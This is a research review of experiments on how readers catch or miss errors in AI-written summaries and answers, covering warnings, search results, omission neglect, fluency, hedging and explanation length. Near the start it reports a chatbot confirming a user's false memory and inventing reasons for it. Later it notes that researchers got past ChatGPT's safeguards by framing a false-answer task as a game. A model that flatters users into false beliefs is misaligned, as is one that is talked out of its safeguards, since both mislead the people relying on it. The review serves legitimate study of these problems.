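A conversation can reinforce an error in ways that a fixed text can't. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) used misleading questions about a robbery, and one participant told the chatbot that the robbers had arrived by car. They had come on foot, but the chatbot confirmed the answer and explained why the car mattered. Deccan Herald reports that people questioned by a chatbot formed 1.7 times as many false memories as people who received misleading information in writing. A written summary is therefore the milder form of the problem. But many products now let readers ask follow-up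 questions, and a model might generate justifications for its summary's errors in the chat.

Readers can do better if they are alert to errors. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained misinformation. The misinformation impaired their memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. The researchers tested two safeguards, which were having people actively look for errors in the report and having them watch body-camera footage.

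The journal abstract calls these safeguards "largely effective", while the group's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), says that they gave "partial protection". Both descriptions suggest that some harm remained. Footage helps, as would be expected, because it gives the reader a source again. The benefit of looking for errors suggests that people remember more than they use when they read a summary without a reason to doubt it. That may also be why telling people that an AI system wrote the text had so little effect in the other experiment, since it didn't give them the task of looking for errors.

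### Answers that readers judge from general knowledge

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 Americans to rate answers to general-knowledge questions. The answers did not summarise any document, so participants had no source to remember and could rely only on their own knowledge and the wording.

GPT-3.5, OpenAI's main free model at the time, wrote three answers to each of 54 questions, one correct, one with subtle errors and one with blatant errors. For example, the correct answer to a question about the sun's colour seen from space was that it appears white. The subtly false answer began with "Surprisingly" and described the sun as pale violet. The blatantly false answer described it as neon green and claimed that space agencies closely guard this secret. Each participant saw 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 ("completely inaccurate")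 to 5 ("completely accurate"). For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that the responses might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

A second experiment, *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), used the same three kinds of answer and the same scale. This time GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote the answers, and each of the 560 participants rated nine. One group saw only the questions and answers. A second group also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third group got a search bar with an editable query already typed in, and had to run the search and upload a screenshot of the results.

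The table shows the average accuracy ratings from both experiments.

| Experiment | What readers had | Correct answers | Subtle errors | Blatant errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fakes of Varying Shades* | Answer only | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| | Answer and warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| *Catch Me if You Search* | Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| | Answer and supplied search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
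| | Answer and their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Even without help, people could tell the three kinds of answer apart to some degree. But in every condition they rated the subtly false answers above the midpoint of 3, so on average they considered those answers more accurate than not.

The correct answers received the same average rating in both experiments when readers had no help, but the false ones were more convincing in the second. Newer models may write more believable falsehoods. The method also changed. Plain instructions were enough to get false answers in the second experiment, whereas in the first the researchers got around ChatGPT's safeguards by presenting the task as a game, which may have encouraged sensational answers like the one about the neon-green sun.

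### Warnings and trust in correct text

The warning lowered the average rating of subtly false answers by 0.16 points and that of blatantly false answers by 0.26, but did not significantly change the ratings of correct answers. This is encouraging, because Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which warnings about misinformation reduced trust in genuine news. In signal-detection terms, their own warning seems to have made readers somewhat better at separating false answers from correct ones. A change of criterion alone would have lowered the ratings of both.

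The warning's effects were small, however. The researchers used partial eta squared, the share of variation in ratings that a factor accounts for after the other factors' contributions are set aside. It was 0.59 for the kind of answer, 0.02 for the warning, and 0.01 for differences in the warning's effect between kinds of answer. How blatant an error was therefore affected ratings far more than a general warning about errors did.

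Detection rates show the same pattern. Without the warning, readers detected 25% of the subtly false answers and 48% of the blatantly false ones. With it, they detected 32% and 57%. Random ratings would detect 40%, as expected if a rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a detection. Readers thus did worse than chance on subtle errors even with the warning. They still rated those answers lower than the correct ones, so they had some idea which were false. But they were reluctant to call an answer inaccurate, and they had little reason to when it was a confident paragraph on an unfamiliar question.

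The false answers may also have been easier to recognise than a model's ordinary errors. A word like "surprisingly" or a reference to secrets can make readers suspicious even if they know nothing about the subject, and a warning may work partly by making them pay attention to such signs. When a model gets a dose or a date wrong by accident, the sentence usually reads just like the correct ones around it. Without such signs, a warning might either have no effect or lower trust in the whole text, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

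### Search results as a partial source

Search results helped more clearly than the warning did. They lowered the ratings of false answers by 0.24 to 0.38 points, depending on the kind of error and on who ran the search. These are effects of 0.30 to 0.38 standard deviations, conventionally considered small to medium. The benefit is clearer in how much higher correct answers scored than subtly false ones: 0.32 points without search results, 0.62 with supplied results, and 0.74 when participants searched for themselves.

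Ratings of false answers did not differ significantly between people who ran the search themselves and people who were given the results. But only those who searched for themselves rated correct answers higher than the group without results did. The quality of the results does not explain this, since about 91% of the searches in each group returned at least one correct answer. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are wary of evidence that an AI system presents for its own claims, and more willing to believe the same evidence when they have found it themselves.

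Confidence was also a better guide to accuracy here than in the experiments with medical notes and articles, where it did not indicate how many errors readers had missed. On correct answers, people who searched for themselves had an average confidence of 4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.91 for people without search results. On false answers, they were not significantly more confident than the group without results.

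Readers still rated the subtly false answers at about 3.4 out of 5, even though a correct answer was on the screen about nine times in ten. Some presumably didn't read the results closely, and others may have let a wrong detail pass because the answer was broadly right. Participants who said they enjoyed analytical thinking were more confident in all their ratings, but they were better only at recognising blatant errors, perhaps because nothing in the text pointed to the subtle ones.

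Like the experiment by Irons and colleagues, this one leaves out people who never check, because it either required participants to search or showed them the results. Participants with search results gave the AI system that wrote the answers an average score of 3.3, compared with 3.55 from those without. A company that makes errors easier to find may therefore make its product less popular, although Nahar and colleagues think that users with real questions may come to value the feature.

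### Rating an answer and relying on a summary

It is fair to question how well these results apply to approving a summary. Participants rated separate answers of a few sentences and had nothing to lose if they were wrong, whereas someone who relies on a summary reads a connected text and then acts on it. But these differences do not all bias the results in the same direction.

Most of the differences between these experiments and reading a summary suggest that people would catch fewer errors in a summary. Asking people to rate accuracy reminds them to think about it, and Spearing and colleagues' results suggest that such reminders matter. In both of Nahar and colleagues' experiments, two thirds of the answers were false, so an attentive participant would soon have learned to be suspicious, whereas a reader of mostly accurate summaries learns to trust them. An error in a summary is also surrounded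 by correct statements that make it more believable, while each false answer in the experiments appeared alone.

The subject matter also makes a difference. Most people know something about the sun, but summaries of private records, meetings and plans consist largely of facts that most readers don't know and can't find with a web search, like the repainted railings in the bridge example. However, the general-knowledge questions came from a collection designed around common misconceptions, so participants' prior beliefs may sometimes have led them to accept a false answer or doubt a true one.

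Higher stakes could help readers of real summaries catch errors. A nurse who is unsure about a dose can ask a colleague, and has good reason to. Participants in the rating experiments could express uncertainty only by giving a middling score, and a 3 might mean indifference or a doubt that would have led them to check with someone. Average ratings therefore can't be converted into a rate of over-reliance.

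In the first of the two experiments, participants could also like, dislike or share each answer before they rated it, which provides some evidence about behaviour. The warning led to more dislikes but had a negligible effect on likes and shares. This suggests that a reader may think less of a text and still pass it on, although clicking a share button in an experiment is a very weak form of reliance.

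### Decisions based on summaries

Experiments on readers' decisions come closer to measuring reliance on summaries, although they reveal less about errors. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an online shopping experiment by researchers at the University of California, San Diego. Participants said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading positive AI summaries of product reviews, compared with 52.3% after reading the original reviews.

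*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, examines how summaries can change the tone of a source. Four small or older language models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews, and another model classed each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's class differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases. Readers would struggle to detect this kind of distortion even with the source, because every sentence of a summary may be accurate while the whole is kinder or harsher than the original.

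The summaries made some products sound better and others worse. The most common change between an Amazon review and its summary was from positive to neutral. For three of the four models, the published figures add up to 7% to 8% of summaries becoming more favourable and about the same share becoming less favourable. The fourth, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, mostly toned praise down. About 4% of summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The shopping experiment therefore shows how much a positive summary can influence a buyer, not the effect of an average summary. The paper reports a hallucination rate of 57.33% in a separate test, in which models judged news too recent for their training data. Live Science gives the figure as 60% and attributes it instead to questions about the products.

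If the two sets of readers and products were comparable, the difference of 31 percentage points means that reading the summary changed at least 31 of every 100 decisions. Readers did not necessarily miss an error in each of those cases. People might be more willing to buy after reading a short, clear text than a long, rambling one, even if the short text is fair. Some readers may have suspected that the summary was too positive and wanted the product anyway. Readers can also miss errors that don't affect their decisions, and researchers who study only decisions would not detect those. To infer missed errors from changed decisions, researchers need to know what was wrong with the summary and what a well-informed reader would have decided, which depends partly on taste when the decision is a purchase.

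The inference is easier when readers form a belief that can be compared with the source. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries of online discussions led people to see polarised threads as balanced, evidently without realising their mistake. *First Impressions* itself studied shoppers, who said they distrusted AI summaries but were swayed by them about twice as often as they reported. Asking readers whether a summary influenced them will therefore not show how much they rely on it.

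## Evidence on noticing missing content

When a summary omits something, such as the loose bolts in the bridge example or a step in a plan, the reader has no statement to doubt. To find the omission, the reader must either list what the summary should cover and check for each item, or go through the source and check that the summary includes everything important.

A reader who searches the source for omissions has to read all of it and judge the importance of each part, whereas verifying a 150-word summary means checking only perhaps a dozen statements. Checking the summary against a list of expected content is quicker than searching the source, but it reveals only omissions of things the reader thought to list.

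Language models also have difficulty noticing missing content. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested language models that check medical notes against the transcript of the consultation. They copied complete notes, then removed a fact from some copies and added or altered a fact in others. Eight versions of the checker scored each note, and the researchers counted how often a flawed copy scored below the original, with ties counting as half. For added or altered facts, the figure was 79% to 94% across the eight versions. For omissions, it was 50% to 63%, and random scoring would achieve 50%.

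Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several answers did not make the checkers useful for finding omissions. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did help. The best of the eight original versions flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Two methods that split the task flagged 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with false-alarm rates of 2.7% and 6.2%. Fox and colleagues, who build such checkers commercially, think a list helps because it gives the model definite things to look for, which an open question about what is missing does not. That reasoning should apply to people too, although they may not fail as often as these models did.

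### Omission neglect

In a 1992 experiment on consumer judgment, David Sanbonmatsu, Frank Kardes and Paul Herr described a camera to people with varying knowledge of cameras. Some read about many good features and others about only a few. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) reports that people with little or moderate knowledge rated the camera about equally highly in both cases and were equally confident, even though the missing features mattered to them. Their ratings became more moderate only when something made them aware that important information was missing.

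The explanation proposed in the 2003 paper is that most people have no fixed list of criteria for judging a camera or a bicycle, so they take their criteria from the description in front of them. To test this, the researchers had 171 students read four comments about a bicycle, supposedly from enthusiasts who had tried it. Some students read about its cornering, comfort, frame and paintwork, and others about its gears and brakes, warranty, weight and ride. After 90 seconds, the researchers took the comments away and asked the students to list the four to eight features that matter most in judging any bicycle. On average, students listed 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four that only the other group had read about.

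The same paper describes a 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein that found a similar pattern with the causes of a breakdown. People estimated how often various faults prevent a car from starting. One group's list had six faults and "all other problems", while another group's list had only three of those faults and the same last category. The second group gave higher figures to the faults still on the list, when they should have moved the share of the three missing faults to "all other problems".

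If readers judge a description by criteria they take from it, even a short one will seem to cover most of what matters. This may be why their confidence does not fall when facts are missing. Readers may also assume that the writer chose the most relevant facts, as people normally do in conversation. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues doubt that this assumption fully explains the effect, because it should influence experts and novices alike, but the experts in the bicycle experiment behaved differently. Still, the assumption could be especially strong with summaries, since a summary is supposed to contain the most important points.

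Relying too heavily on the given facts helps explain why people think well of a product after reading a few good things about it, but it does less to explain why they feel sure. In two further experiments, both about cars, students who gave more weight to the features they had read about also rated the car more highly, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.41. The correlations with confidence were only 0.05 and 0.16, which could be due to chance.

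### Expertise, comparison and lists of criteria

Knowing the subject seems to help people notice missing content. In the bicycle experiment, students who did badly on a short test about bicycles listed 2.31 of the features they had read about and 1.00 of the others. Those who did well listed 2.22 and 1.78, a difference that could be due to chance. This group had only 18 students, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The 1992 camera experiment also found that experts were less prone to extreme ratings based on limited information.

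The two car experiments tested whether the situation can help people notice missing information when they lack knowledge. In the first, 83 students read about a car with a low price and three good features. Some also read about a second car at the same price with six good features, none of which the first description mentioned. In the second experiment, 98 students read about a car with three good features, then divided 100 percentage points among a list of features by importance before rating the car. The list was either short, with only the three described features and "all other attributes", or full, with six more features.

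| What students had | Rating of the car (−4 to +4) | Confidence (−4 to +4) | Was the information enough? (0 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car only | 1.29 | 1.58 | 3.31 |
| A second, more fully described car | 0.66 | 1.11 | 2.73 |
| Short list of criteria | 1.65 | 1.18 | 3.90 |
| Full list of criteria | 0.31 | 0.88 | 3.12 |

The second car and the full list both lowered the ratings. Students gave the three features they had read about 80.8% of the importance with the short list and 34.7% with the full list. Confidence fell slightly in both experiments, but neither drop was statistically significant.

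The last column suggests that omission neglect occurs partly because people don't ask themselves whether they have enough information. When asked whether the three features were enough, students in every condition gave a low average score, yet their average confidence stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

These results don't show that students worked out what was missing. The second car had twice as many good features, so the first may simply have looked worse beside it. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues acknowledge that this contrast could have contributed. None of the experiments asked students to name the missing information, so the results don't give a detection rate. A reader who thinks less of a summary may still approve it without asking about the loose bolts.

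Sanbonmatsu and colleagues recommend choosing criteria before looking at the evidence. Their own experiment did not test exactly this, because the researchers wrote the list of criteria and gave it to students after they had read about the car. But the bicycle experiment gives a reason to follow the recommendation. Students who wrote their own criteria after reading the comments tended to repeat what they had just read, so a checklist written after reading a summary may have the same gaps as the summary.

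Written criteria can also help people agree on what counts as an omission. Fox and colleagues had pairs of language models grade how much it would matter if a note left out particular facts. Without a written standard, the models agreed barely more often than chance. With one, agreement was much better, although the model pairs and the sets of facts were also different. A clinician from outside the study then graded 12 findings by the same standard, giving nine the same grade and the other three a grade one step away.

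### Clinicians who search for omissions

Physicians who use AI tools at work often report omissions, but measuring the share they catch requires a list of all the omissions. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, made such a list for summaries of doctor-patient conversations and hospital records. Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, wrote the summaries. GPT-5 then used a human-written summary to judge which source sentences were important, and labelled the ones that Llama's summary did not cover as omissions.

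Three clinicians, who also co-wrote the paper, read each source and its summary, highlighted source sentences they considered important but missing from the summary, and edited the summary. In 38 unaided reviews, they highlighted an average of 50.4% of the labelled omissions. The individual rates were 70%, 63% and 20%, so the average is a poor guide to what another clinician would find.

The clinicians made about 33 highlights per review, and only 15.2% of these matched an omission that GPT-5 had labelled. Judging from the paper's figures, a typical source had 80 to 90 sentences. If so, the clinicians highlighted nearly 40% of the text, and somebody who highlighted that much at random would have found nearly 40% of the omissions. The clinicians found 50.4%, which is not much better. Disagreement about what is important may explain some of the mismatch between the highlights and the labels,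 but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because when two clinicians labelled a sample of documents sentence by sentence, GPT-5 agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other.

In another 37 reviews, software marked source sentences that seemed important and missing. The clinicians then highlighted 60.3% of the omissions themselves, an improvement that could be due to chance. Bedi and colleagues emphasise a higher figure, 79.0%, which counts every omission that either the clinician or the software marked. But the clinicians highlighted only about half of the sentences that the software marked, so some of the omissions in the higher figure may have had no effect on the review. In GPT-5's check of 70 edited summaries, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without the software, so marking more omissions did not lead to more complete summaries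 by this automatic measure.

### Radiologists who proofread reports

In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), twelve radiologists in China proofread 100 emergency reports that doctors had written. Half of the reports were correct, and the other half contained 64 planted errors, including 12 omissions. The radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of the omissions. The best reader caught 11 of the 12, and the worst caught five, or 42%. (The abstract gives one junior radiologist a rate of 25%, but the detailed results show no radiologist below 42%.) Each radiologist raised false alarms on between 2% and 8% of the reports.

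These omissions were easier to find than the missing bolts. A radiology report has a findings section, which describes the images, and an impression, which sums up the findings. In one of the paper's examples, the findings describe thickened tissue and fluid in the sinuses, but the impression reads "Normal study". A reader can catch this by comparing the two sections, because the source for the impression is in the same report. Shen and colleagues also count a missing "no" as an omission, as when "no fracture" becomes "fracture", but this is a distortion, because it leaves a false statement that the reader can doubt.

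The senior radiologists caught 75% of the omissions, those of middle rank 67%, and the residents, who were still in training, 44%. This fits the idea that experts know what a report should contain. But the seniors also caught 88% of the inserted errors, such as "abnormal" in place of "normal", while the residents caught 41%, so experience helped at least as much with these. The seniors may simply have been better proofreaders. The study had only four people in each rank, 12 omissions and eight insertions, which is too few to tell whether experience helps more with one kind of error.

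### Omissions compared with fabrications

Three experiments allow a rough comparison of how often readers catch omissions and fabrications. For expert readers, none of them supports the common claim that omissions are harder to catch. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study of drafted replies caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the objective errors.

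| Experiment | Readers | Omissions caught | Added or altered content caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | 3 clinicians with the source | 50.4% | 47% |
| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists with the report | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 physicians with the patient's message | About 25% to 33% | About 25% to 33% |

The similarity within each row is less convincing than it looks. In the first row, the clinicians highlighted omissions, but the 47% is the share of unsupported sentences that they removed or rewrote. One clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch, so a rewritten sentence does not prove that anyone noticed the error in it. The radiologists' figures depend on 20 planted errors, and if the omissions were more obvious than the other errors, that could easily hide a real difference of 10 or 20 percentage points. The physicians saw only four flawed drafts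 in total. One blamed a child's dangerous symptoms on a stomach bug, so if the researchers counted it as an omission, it also contained a wrong statement that the physicians could doubt.

These results are consistent with omission neglect. The students judging bicycles and cars mostly knew little about them, had no source to consult, and were not asked to find gaps. The clinicians and radiologists were searching for errors in their own field, with a source or something close to one in front of them. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study had no list of errors to look for, but they knew what a reply to a patient with urgent symptoms should contain. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues' account predicts that such readers will be less prone to omission neglect because they bring their own criteria.

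Expertise is probably part of the reason for the similar rates, but the physicians were still far from reliable, missing at least two thirds of the omissions.

Readers who have neither expertise nor the source are in a worse position, but even for them it isn't obvious that omissions are harder to notice than false claims. In the bridge example, these readers would find it as hard to tell that the repainted railings are false as to tell that the loose bolts are missing. But a cautious reader can ask the engineer about the railings, while a reader who has never thought about bolts can only ask a general question, such as whether anything makes the bridge unsafe to cross.

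Some omissions are also partial. Fox and colleagues found that about a third of the facts in their medical notes appeared in more than one place, so a summary can drop a fact from the section where a reader would look for it and still mention it elsewhere. Their most precise checker flagged none of the 57 notes in which the dropped fact was fully restated elsewhere, and they found no published figures on how often people notice such omissions. To learn whether people find omissions harder to notice than altered facts, researchers would need to give similar readers the same summary with a fact either removed or altered. The 500 pairs of notes that Fox and colleagues published could be a starting point, but they did not test people on them.

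## Experiments on fluency, confident tone and length

A summary that is easy to read, confident and detailed may be no more accurate than one that is clumsy, hesitant and brief. In the bridge example, the summary gives a load limit of 8 tonnes, but the engineer's note gives 3. "The bridge can carry 8 tonnes" is easier to read than "8 tonnes is the load for which the bridge has capacity". "The bridge can certainly carry 8 tonnes" sounds more confident, and "The bridge can carry 8 tonnes because its deck is sound" is longer because it adds a reason. All four sentences contain the same distortion, so if readers believe some more than others, the wording must be the cause.

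To measure the effect of fluency, tone or length, researchers need to change that property while keeping the facts the same. Experiments on tone and length have come close to this, but most used answers to questions rather than summaries. The best-controlled experiments on fluency used single sentences. Studies of longer texts usually changed something besides fluency.

### Ease of reading

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Students judged the harder statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often. A statement's colour has no bearing on whether it is true, so processing fluency alone seems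 to have made the statements more believable, which psychologists call the truth effect.

The effect of colour was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to process, has an effect of about half a standard deviation. People can also unlearn the link between ease and truth. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, taught participants to associate ease with falsehood, and this worked better when the ease came from colour contrast than from repetition. Readers might likewise stop treating smoothness as a sign of accuracy, but only if they kept finding errors in smooth summaries.

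Colour contrast is very different from prose style. *Metacognitive experiences as information*, a review by Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2020), lists other things that affect ease of processing, including legible handwriting, print fonts, clear sound and familiar accents. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), viewers rated the credibility of the same message at 6.2 out of 7 in a clear video and 5.8 in a blurred one. However, 126 viewers of the blurred video thought it had been digitally altered in some way, compared with 22 viewers of the clear one, and people who suspected alteration found the message less credible. Suspicion may therefore explain the difference better than difficulty of processing does. Clumsy prose could also arouse suspicion, because readers may infer that a careless writer got the facts wrong too.

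Polished prose was once a sign of competence, though an imperfect one, because it took education and editing. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that a language model produces it whether or not the content is true. Model-written text can also be easier to read. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants who compared pairs of texts found the AI-written one easier to read about 70% of the time.

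Zhang and colleagues had 81 participants rate true summaries and fluent fabricated ones. When participants weren't shown how much evidence supported each summary, they rated the fabricated ones 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78. That difference could be due to chance, so there was no sign that readers could tell them apart. When an indicator showed the amount of supporting evidence, participants rated true summaries 4.15 points higher than fabricated ones. But the researchers had set the indicator to be right every time. When they tested their automatic version on 200 real model answers, it ranked a sound answer above a hallucinated one only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

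This experiment shows how poorly readers tell true summaries from false ones when both are equally polished. It included no clumsy summaries for comparison, so it doesn't show that polish caused the problem. Readers who knew nothing about the subject might have done just as badly with clumsy ones.

Studies of scientific abstracts give mixed evidence that polish increases trust. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 readers with a background in machine learning judged three abstracts for each of several papers: the original, a language model's edit of the original, and one the model wrote from the full paper. Overall, readers preferred the edited abstract 45% of the time and each of the others 27% to 28% of the time. This may not be a reward for polish, because the preference came mainly from readers who knew how each abstract had been produced. Those who didn't know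 showed no significant preference.

Readers who didn't know who had written the abstracts also trusted all three kinds about equally. On a scale from −2 to +2, average trust was 0.38 for the originals, 0.28 for the edited abstracts and 0.51 for the model's own. Readers were no better than chance at guessing who had written what. Of 33 judgements of abstracts that the model had written by itself, 20 named a human author and only 3 were right. One reader of a model-written abstract praised its author as "a well educated researcher". Akpinar and colleagues did not check whether the abstracts were accurate, so we can't tell how much of this trust was misplaced. They also used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, whose prose may be less persuasive than that of current models.

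Readability had a clearer effect on people who edited abstracts. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that people were more confident in their edits when they started from an AI-written abstract, mostly because they found it more readable. Yet when the editors didn't know where the draft had come from, reviewers accepted edited AI-written and human-written abstracts about equally often. More confident editors may be slower to look for problems in a draft, although the study did not test this.

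Having the source at hand can offset the appeal of readable text, but only if the source is easy to follow. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people translations beside the original texts. Some translations prioritised easy reading, while others kept more of the original's content. People rated the more faithful translations higher for simple stories, but there was no reliable difference for difficult literary and philosophical prose. Readers may have missed what the readable version had lost, or noticed and thought the loss worthwhile. A single rating of overall quality can't distinguish these explanations, but in either case readers would have accepted an unfaithful version with the source on the screen.

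### Confident wording

People rely much more on answers that express certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on answers introduced by different phrases. They relied on 96% of answers that began "I am certain it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between similar phrases mean little.

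General warnings of possible inaccuracy had small effects in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how hedges on individual answers affect readers when the answer is right and when it is wrong. They had 404 people, in four groups, answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI answers. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four right and four wrong, and could consult any other source. One of these three groups saw no hedges. In another, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

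The hedges were added at random to right and wrong answers. Every question had only two possible answers, so a person who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had agreed with the AI. The agreement rates in the table are calculated on this basis from the published accuracy figures, which are estimates from a statistical model.

| Group | Answers | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
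|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | All | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person hedges | Without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| | With a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | Without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| | With a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |
| No AI | Same answer unaided | 77.9% | 35.3% |

Hedged wording therefore lowers trust in both correct and wrong content. The first-person hedge reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 8 percentage points and with correct answers by 3. The impersonal hedge reduced agreement by about 15 points for wrong answers and 12 for correct ones. If disagreeing with the AI counts as flagging its answer, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.3 with and without the first-person hedge, and fell from about 1.2 to 0.9 with the impersonal one. The hedges mainly made people more willing to disagree. By themselves, they could hardly have helped people tell wrong answers from correct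 ones, since their placement gave no information about which answers were wrong.

Even so, people who saw first-person hedges answered 72.8% of the questions correctly overall, compared with 63.9% in the group without hedges, and they were no less accurate when the AI was right. This may be partly because a hedge prompted some of them to check. They reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. They also seem to have become more cautious about wrong answers that had no hedge. The group that saw impersonal hedges answered 67.9% correctly, a smaller improvement that could be due to chance.

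People still accepted about half of the wrong answers that came with a hedge. People who saw no AI answers did best, getting 74.2% correct, although this result depends on the AI being wrong half of the time. First-person hedges also lowered people's average willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a larger effect. Participants judged whether a worker had placed a puzzle piece as instructed. They accepted 78.3% of wrong moves when the worker's message was generic, 57.1% when it described the move in more detail, and 36.4% when it was hedged. Participants who could see the board accepted 30.1%, so even readers who had the source missed some errors.

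Hedging also lowered people's overall ratings of how correct the moves were, from 77.6 to 56.1 out of 100. Less trust was an improvement here, because only 36% of the pieces were in the right place. The hedged messages also widened the gap between people's ratings of correct and wrong moves. But that gap did not show a similar increase in another version, which hedged only where a measure of uncertainty exceeded a threshold. People also accepted 50.2% of the wrong moves. Hedges based on a model's own uncertainty will help only if that uncertainty is a good guide to its errors.

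Models' spontaneous hedges are a poor guide to which answers are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. If a reader doubted exactly the hedged answers, these would be the reader's detection and false-alarm rates, which give a d′ of about 0.5. That reader would do better than chance but would still accept three quarters of the errors.

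These experiments all used answers or puzzle moves rather than summaries, where hedges are harder to interpret. If a bridge "may" need repairs according to a summary of an engineer's note, the hedge could reflect the engineer's doubt about the bridge or the model's uncertainty about what the engineer wrote. A reader without the note can't tell which. Removing every hedge would misrepresent the note by dropping the engineer's own doubts.

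Rewriting is closer to summarising than question answering is, and it can unintentionally remove a source's hedges. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), language models passed scientific texts from one to the next about a hundred times, and hedged language became more assertive. Readers' trust in a hedged text rose from 3.56 to 4.30 on a seven-point scale. The loss of hedges can't fully explain this rise, because the texts changed in other ways too, and trust in a text that was already assertive rose even more, from 3.19 to 4.36. The study also found signs that the extra credibility did not lead to a matching change in what people intended to do.

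### Longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the probability the model assigned to each answer. Researchers can read out these probabilities, but users don't normally see them. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, a Google model from 2023, answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Readers saw each answer with the model's explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

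The researchers used the area under the curve, or AUC, to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, while readers' confidence scored 0.59 to 0.60. Under the usual bell-curve assumption, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and 0.3 for the readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by overestimating the models' accuracy.

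In a second experiment, with 179 people, the explanations varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The shortest gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", and had a median of 9 words. Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones 64 to 115. Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with only a statement of confidence, and more confident still when the explanation was long.

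Longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without an explanation, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference. Length worked rather like a change of criterion, making readers less inclined to doubt any answer, right or wrong. It is reasonable to trust an answer more when it comes with reasons if the reader can assess them, but these readers mostly couldn't. When they overruled the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

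In the puzzle experiment, by contrast, people accepted fewer wrong moves when the messages were more detailed, probably because they could compare the description with the instruction. Detail may help readers catch errors if they have something to check it against, but only reassure them otherwise. The same could be true of summaries, but neither experiment tested one. A longer summary can also leave out less, which is a good reason to prefer it. The explanations that Steyvers and colleagues varied did not differ in how much they left out, since each supported a single answer.

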